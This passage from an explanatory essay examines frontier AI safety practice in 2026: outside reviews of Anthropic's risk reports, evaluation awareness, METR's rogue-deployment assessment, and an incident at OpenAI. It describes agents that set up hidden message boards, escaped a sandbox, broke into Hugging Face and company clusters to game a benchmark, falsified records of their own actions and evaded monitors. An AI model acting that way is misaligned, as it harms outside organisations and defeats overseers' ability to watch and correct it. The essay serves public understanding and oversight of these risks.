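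Much of the problem was a survey in which Anthropic staff described how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It had also found in its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that the argument itself did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

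METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the February report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This evidence is good reason to believe the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to use a new model. A safety case should justify that decision when the company makes it, before months of use can show whether it was right.

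The next review, on 20 October, covered the misalignment chapter with the eight claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. The three METR researchers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the argument made sense but not whether the evidence was accurate. They had narrower access than METR had for its pilot assessment of AI agents inside four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up the review by saying that the researchers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

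Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes to wording and method during Anthropic's checks but changed no conclusions. But a veto is a problem even if nobody uses it, because the public sees only the reviews that a company allows and might never learn that a harsher one existed.

METR had far better access for its 5 November review, which covered automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

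An early-warning threshold is supposed to give the company time to prepare before the danger becomes serious. Anthropic said in the stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met its automated-research threshold, almost four months after the date METR was assessing. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic lost much of its time to prepare. The low risk in July wouldn't excuse the delay, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

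Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR was free to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

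McCandlish's concern is legitimate, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could well increase the danger the review assessed. But if the method is withheld, the public has to trust METR's judgement, and critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

### Why a clean record proves so little

Even a reviewer with full access would struggle to confirm that a risk is as low as one in a million a year. Extending HSE's rule for industrial accidents to an accident that kills 10,000 people gives roughly that limit.

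Suppose a system has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, independent of other years. The chance that it runs for n years without one is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the risk is below p, we need enough years without a catastrophe that a system with risk p would have only a 5% chance of matching that record. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3. After n years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is therefore about 3/n.

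After 100 clean years, the bound is 3%. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean system-years, where a system-year is one system running for one year. A company running 1,000 separate systems would need 3,000 years, and the systems would have to stay the same throughout.

Running far more than 1,000 copies of Claude doesn't give Anthropic that many independent trials, because the copies share the same weights. If a particular situation triggers dangerous behaviour in one copy, it may do so in all of them. For hidden misalignment, the number of trials is closer to the number of different models than to the number of conversations. A company that had used 20 models for a year each without a catastrophe could rule out only a yearly risk above about 15% per model. The real risk may be far lower, but the company couldn't show that from its clean record.

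Engineers in other industries have the same problem and get around it by testing components. If a disaster requires several safeguards to fail together, they can estimate how often each one fails and multiply the rates. Three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, will all fail together in one case in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). An AI company can test each safeguard several hundred times in a week, so this method appears to solve the problem.

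But the layers have to fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that disables all three layers. That cause occurs 0.1% of the time, so the combined failure rate is at least one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if the layers were independent. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely lower it. The company would have to find and remove the shared cause, or add a layer that it can't affect.

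Several things could cause AI safeguards to fail together. A model that recognises when people are testing it may pass the alignment tests and also behave well wherever it expects monitoring. An AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the model it watches, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. Anthropic used Claude to search for misbehaviour by Claude, and the August report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Such reviews can be useful, since no human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, but they aren't independent.

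Safeguards can also fail simply because they aren't switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the same risk report. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing a filter's accuracy can't reveal this problem, because the filter may work perfectly wherever it is switched on. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests but 2% of all traffic never passes through it, the true failure rate is about 3%, mostly because of the unfiltered traffic. A safety case therefore needs evidence that each safeguard is running everywhere the case relies on it.

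### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Models are getting better at telling tests from real use, an ability companies call evaluation awareness.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness by examining a model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit. Among earlier models, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

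OpenAI's models show a similar trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This matters for any argument like Anthropic's Claim 1 because it suggests that tests and monitoring, which a company might use to back each other up, are becoming weaker evidence at the same time.

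We can't tell from the 43% figure how far to discount the test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests at random, testers will see it misbehave in an average of 0.57 tests per 1,000. They can correct for this by multiplying the observed rate by about 1.75, which hardly matters when the other estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

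But models probably find it easiest to recognise the tests most likely to provoke serious misbehaviour, because those scenarios are among the most contrived. In one, for example, the model discovers that the company is about to replace it. If the model recognises all of these tests and mistakes only ordinary ones for real use, testers may see no serious misbehaviour, however often it would occur outside tests.

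cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often the model recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour, or even in which direction. A company could find out more by running the same scenarios twice, once normally and once after suppressing the internal signals linked to test recognition. If behaviour stays the same, then the test results are probably sound even for a model that recognises many tests. This is also what Anthropic asks of Claude in its Constitution, which tells it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

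### How low is "low"?

Anthropic expresses its conclusions in phrases such as "low", "very low" and "somewhat unlikely". A reader can't multiply them or compare them with a limit. If "low" means 10%, two low factors multiply to 1%, but if it means 1%, they multiply to 0.01%, a risk 100 times smaller.

The change from "very low" to "low" is just as hard to interpret. The risk may have doubled or grown fiftyfold. Anthropic may also believe that the risk was higher all along and the incidents only revealed it. These possibilities call for different responses, and the public can't tell which one Anthropic means.

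There is a case for describing risk in words rather than numbers, because nobody has good data on the chance that a model is secretly misaligned. A figure such as 0.18% would imply that somebody does, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts would fully apply to it. METR also uses "low" and "very low" in its reviews.

But a company doesn't need precise figures to do better than this. It could say that it uses "very low" for anything below one in 10,000 a year and "low" for anything between that and one in 100. Reviewers could then dispute which range the risk falls in. At present, when METR and Anthropic agree that a risk is "low", their estimates may be far apart. Ranges like these would also let people tell whether the risk exceeds a public limit, if a government ever sets one.

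### Are safety cases worth writing?

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call safety cases an aspiration, so the lack of one won't stop a release, and the company is free to publish the arguments that work and set aside those that don't. The best defence of OpenAI's caution is that complete safety cases for frontier models may not be possible yet. METR found that Anthropic had failed to support even a conclusion that METR itself believed. If a rule required a finished safety case before every release, staff under pressure might well produce one that only looked finished. OpenAI could still publish its unfinished arguments before each important decision, with the gaps marked.

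Safety engineers have a different complaint. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. In established industries, engineers usually begin a safety case during design, so what they learn from it can change the product. The safety case also covers the staff and procedures around the machine. Anthropic's August report was about models that were already in use, and the company published it a month after the date it covers. A report written that late is more likely to defend decisions the company has already made than to influence them.

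A company can decide before training what evidence it would need and what result would make it stop. It may not be able to do all of this work in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. But a lift manufacturer also knows what would count as failing the drop test before it knows whether the brake will pass. Anthropic does have a review process before internal deployment, which the August report describes.

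The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI, argues, more basically, that confidence in such arguments is unreasonable. Nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to predict what they would do in every situation. Evidence from models that people can still control may also mislead us about models that they can't, and if we can't recover from the first serious failure, we won't be able to learn from it.

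The best reply is that Anthropic claims only that the risk from two models was low at a particular date. That claim depends partly on what those models could not yet do, and Anthropic openly says that larger models might differ suddenly. METR, which has sharply criticised Anthropic's reasoning, reached the same conclusion about both the misalignment and the automated-research risks. Even if MIRI is right about a future superhuman system, the risk from Mythos 5 could still have been low.

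Writing the reports has also brought problems to light. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to think that Anthropic was volunteering a lot of alarming information. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic hadn't left out the worst. The months in which the filters were off are a good example of such a disclosure, since an outsider would have had little chance of discovering them.

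Anthropic's claim is narrow enough to avoid MIRI's objection, but that also limits how long the claim is useful. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than four months after the date that the August report covers. One of Anthropic's strongest arguments was that a model isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that argument has to be made again for each new model.

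## What have inspections and incidents shown about practice inside the companies?

A company's risk report describes its safeguards as the company understands them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave an outside group, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before they act. They also told METR a good deal about how their staff used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

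### METR's test of means, motive and opportunity

METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It asked what harmful actions the agents were capable of (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt would get past the safeguards (opportunity).

To judge whether AI agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to anticipate an opponent, and a rogue deployment would need all three in order to last.

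METR judged agents' motives mostly by what they had done in its own tests and in incidents that companies had reported, some of them privately. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. When a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish it, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

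Models' opportunity to misbehave depended largely on monitoring. The models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that reads this reasoning has a good chance of spotting a complicated plan. The companies' monitors had caught plenty of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied. METR also had a researcher work inside Anthropic for some weeks, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the human equivalent of a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did.

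METR judged that agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going once the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR acknowledges several weaknesses in the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The four that stayed could remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing details mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, because it depends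 on good relations with them. But no company could veto the report, whereas Anthropic could veto METR's October review of its misalignment chapter. The report is therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about which is the most careful.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report appears to have come out by early December. METR will also assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

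### The attack on Hugging Face

On 12 May, a week before METR published its report, an agent in a training run at OpenAI left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had not meant the agents in that run to communicate. Two weeks later, an agent found a way onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The people who later handled the security response did not know that agents had used the service as a message board, or understand how significant this was.

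By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. Security staff closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed testing.

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

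The agents soon had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of whom passed on parts of the work. Most of the activity by 10 July was about cheating on the benchmark, and about 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

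The incident began on 9 July, when an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing platform, and gained a base for later attacks. On 11 July agents entered Hugging Face's systems through previously unknown security flaws. They ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents targeted OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research computing clusters.

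Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an autonomous AI agent, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, eleven days after the second message board appeared. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

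These events are fairly consistent with METR's spring assessment. The agents' joint project was large but not robust, and OpenAI began shutting it down the day it noticed. But the agents had little need for robustness while nobody was looking for them. The response on 5 July is more worrying, because security staff were working on the service the agents had been using and still missed the larger problem.

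### How several safeguards failed at once

OpenAI had tested the sandbox meant to contain the agents, but they escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Two other kinds of protection might have stopped them, but OpenAI wasn't using either on these tests.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This probably overstates somewhat how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them with what it learned from the incident, and monitors adjusted after an incident will usually detect that same incident. The claim also doesn't cover agents that try to get around the monitors.

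The other was the set of instructions, filters and automatic reviews that OpenAI puts around its models for customers. In later experiments, the instructions and software from ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Even that may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If 1,000 out of 50,000 agents would look for a way out, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

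OpenAI had reserved its strongest monitoring for the work it considered most dangerous, which did not include internal tests of hacking ability. That one judgement removed a safeguard that a risk assessment might have counted as independent of the sandbox, and it left OpenAI relying on staff to notice and report trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

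### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. By both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score. Their break-in at Hugging Face was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the flags.

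This matches the motive METR had described in the spring, and it is less alarming than a bid for power would have been. But an agent with a narrow goal can still learn skills that are useful for much worse goals. The agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Falsified records make a model harder to monitor, whether it is hiding a cheat or something more serious.

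OpenAI also found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that the training reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. So the training probably made the behaviour more likely, and the model continued it in the test.

Some agents refused to take part. One noted in its reasoning that other agents were clearly hacking infrastructure and that it should not join in, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Companies mostly test models one at a time, but a model that behaves well alone may not when another agent tells it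 to go ahead.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but apart from the redactions the investigators noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report or its planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and determine whether the developer's countermeasures would address them, which could take weeks or months. The outside evidence about what the agents did in July is therefore much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI has fixed the cause. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent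 similar incidents.

### Other breaches in 2026

Other companies had this problem too, and OpenAI had cases besides the one involving Hugging Face. The Anthropic incidents below led to the company's higher risk rating in August. Inc. Russia reported the breaches by Meta's models. ITPro mentions an OpenAI case involving an Australian government website. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes one involving a government statistics site, which may be the same case.

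| Company | What its models did | What is known about the discovery or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gained access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents, during tests that were supposed to be simulations | Anthropic found three by searching old transcripts in July, and the fourth, from January, in August |
| Meta | Gained unintended internet access during safety tests and broke into outside systems | Press reports named Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic |
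| OpenAI | Hacked an Australian government website | It came out in the wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Bypassed access controls on a government statistics site during training to get data, and used test cryptocurrency without permission | OpenAI published the case under its disclosure policy |
| OpenAI | Reached the internet during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot | OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes |

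The full number is much larger. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, California sued the company, alleging that agents had escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents. OpenAI's total may be high partly because, after July, it broadly reviewed its models' past activity.

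These counts don't show how likely a catastrophe is. If we take California's figure at face value, 80 escapes without a catastrophe rule out only a risk above about 4% per escape (3 ÷ 80), by the same reasoning that applies to years without a catastrophe. Even a 1% risk per escape would make a catastrophe more likely than not over the next 80. The true risk may be thousands of times lower, since causing mass harm would do little to help an agent that is trying to get a better test score. But 80 escapes are too few to show that, so the evidence would have to come from studying what agents can do and what they try to do.

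### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also isolated the weights of the model behind most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks.

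OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work.

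On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise exploited a configuration error and contacted the outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took eleven days. But OpenAI was still slow to stop the work, and if the alert was of the most serious kind, it took about five times as long as its rule allowed.

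OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and added two independent layers of barriers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By mid-November OpenAI had publicly rated a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement.

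The pauses show that a frontier company can stop valuable work when it is alarmed enough. They are weaker evidence that it would stop in time, since both the July and the September measures came after agents had already reached outside systems. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Three days before restarting, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It publicly explained the restart on 23 October, three weeks later, so outsiders could not question its reasons beforehand.

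According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch, OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic has also delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said its decision was unrelated to security incidents.

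### The new safeguards

On 18 November, OpenAI described how its protections now change as a model moves from research to employee use and then to release. These protections combine alignment training, isolation, filters and monitoring, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm, or alert people in time.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Research may also involve much larger groups of agents than customers use. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics.

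A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop the model. Frontier research models are also cut off if Control Room becomes unavailable. In September, though, nearly all the delay came before anyone gave the instruction. The automatic pause is therefore probably the more important change, at least for agents that monitors catch going online. For subtler misbehaviour, someone still has to decide to give the instruction.

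A model's isolation mostly ends when employees start using it for their work. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it would behave. Once employees are using the model, monitors watch everything it does, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. For release, OpenAI adds more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models, and looks for misuse across customers' accounts.

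The plan addresses July's failures more directly than OpenAI's earlier policies did, especially by monitoring all internal use of tools. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments cannot be breached. But most of what the public knows about how well the plan works comes from OpenAI.

The main outside check of OpenAI's AI monitoring system so far covers an older version. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let coding agents act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on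 22 October.

OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. It may well be true, since OpenAI had good reason to fix flaws that outsiders had pointed out. The findings matter mainly for the claim that OpenAI's monitors would have caught the July agents early. Monitors are much less reassuring if an agent can hide from them, and the July agents had already put a lot of effort into tampering with records.

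### David Robinson's account

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay that thezvi quotes at length, Robinson argues that new rules won't be enough without a change in culture. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and, as far as he knows, never met a colleague with experience in aircraft safety or preventing nuclear meltdowns.

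Robinson thinks frontier companies should be run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow, careful planning that an ordinary human mistake can't lead to disaster. Before companies build significantly more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. In his view, more staff and money won't solve that second problem, because nobody yet knows how to solve it.

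Robinson is one former employee and can speak only for the colleagues he met. But he knew OpenAI's safety process from the inside and, according to thezvi, is not especially worried about human extinction, so it is hard to dismiss him as someone who arrived expecting the worst. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, replied that the core of the criticism was "substantial and correct". He thinks practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. Achiam was giving his own view, but OpenAI had already conceded in August that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

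OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Any employee can also propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. These changes are sensible, but a rule about raising concerns helps only if staff believe that managers want to hear them. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, though no court has ruled on that claim yet.

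The problem may not be confined to OpenAI. thezvi considers Anthropic's safety culture much stronger, but has met people there who assume the company will muddle through because it is better at operations than its competitors. Robinson directs his criticism at the whole industry.

His essay also revived an argument about learning from experience. OpenAI has long favoured "iterative deployment", releasing models in stages and fixing problems as they appear. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, now regrets helping to spread the idea. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended it, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale up much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage replied that he does not object to learning things that can only be learned from experience, but that companies use the idea as an excuse to ship products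 with flaws they already know about. OpenAI's July tests were internal, but they fit his complaint. In late May, a team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and six weeks later the company started tens of thousands more agents with its monitors off.

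## Can careful companies lower the risk while others compete?

Even if OpenAI fixes all of these problems, the public still faces the risk from every other company's models. Suppose five companies train frontier models. Four of them each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the fifth, which is less careful, has a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.98), or about 2.4% a year. Eliminating the risk from the four careful companies would lower the total to 2%, while halving the fifth company's risk would lower it to about 1.4%.

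Careful companies make little difference in the example because it assumes that risk depends mostly on carelessness. For loss of control, risk may depend more on how capable a company's models are, because a model that can't escape a sandbox is fairly safe even if the company running it is careless. Suppose instead that the most careful company is also the most advanced, and that its safeguards cut the yearly risk from its models by 80%, from 10% to 2%. The other four companies use no safeguards, but their models are so much weaker that each adds only 0.2%. The total is about 2.8%, and most of it comes from the most careful company. If that company's safeguards cut its risk by 95% instead, the total would fall to about 1.3%.

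This holds only while the others stay behind. If all four catch up with the leader and still use no safeguards, each carries a 10% risk a year and the total annual risk rises to about 35%, almost regardless of what the leader does. In the long run, a careful leader helps mainly if its competitors adopt good safeguards by the time they catch up.

### The race to the top

Anthropic tries to lower the risk by showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to get other companies to adopt them. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". Hiring is his most specific example. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the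 same effect. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods, which others can copy, and its analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry.

Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, went further in September with the line "You can't do safety from second place". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists that line among the topics of an interview. Amodei's account doesn't support a claim that strong. Anthropic has to attract good researchers to influence competitors through hiring, and it has to sell a good alternative to influence them through customers. It can do both without having the most capable model in the world.

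Some safety practices did spread between companies. Anthropic credits its 2023 safety framework with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and with the laws in California and New York that later adopted the idea. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accepts this as a real success. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI made the same commitment within days. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is highly critical of the company but says it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

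Other practices did not spread:

- Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block a good deal of legitimate research, enough that biologists joke about them. Competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive.
- Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. Amodei believes it is still the only frontier company with this rule.
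- The promise to pause when safeguards fall short did not become an industry standard, and Anthropic itself withdrew it.
- Anthropic hoped its framework would help to create a consensus about how dangerous particular models are. It didn't, especially in biology.

Competitors seem to copy a practice more readily when it loses them few customers. Publishing a framework loses fewer customers than adding a filter that annoys paying biologists. Embedded evaluators are a greater burden because companies have to expose trade secrets to them, and competitors have only partly copied this practice. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access it promised.

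Companies can also copy bad practices, as they did with Anthropic's clause on careless competitors.

### The cost of staying in front

Amodei admits "a real tension" in his strategy, because a company that stays ahead also speeds up the field. Competitors see from each stronger model what is possible and feel pressure to match it. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety. If he is right that even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate for superintelligence, the harm from that race outweighs the benefit of better safety.

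Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each year of safety research before AI reaches some dangerous level of ability cuts the eventual risk by a fifth. If Anthropic's work at the frontier makes AI reach that level a year sooner, it raises the risk by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Anthropic's example would then have to cut the whole industry's risk by a fifth to offset that increase. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is hard to check Amodei's belief that the company's record validates the strategy.

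Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining (the long first phase of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thinks many people at OpenAI haven't fully grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but feel they must get there first despite the risk because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If several companies reason like this, each will race because of the others, even if all would prefer to go slower. Coxon thinks no company should decide in its own Slack channel to start the final stage of such a race, and that rushing to solve alignment would be justified only if people were extraordinarily confident that no better path existed.

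His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as saying Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

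Coxon's statement is stronger evidence about the pressure on these companies than about specific failures of safety. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, as he told Axios, and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, since people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip oversight steps. He also had little to gain financially from the attention, because he left before any of his shares vested.

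### Calvin and Amodei

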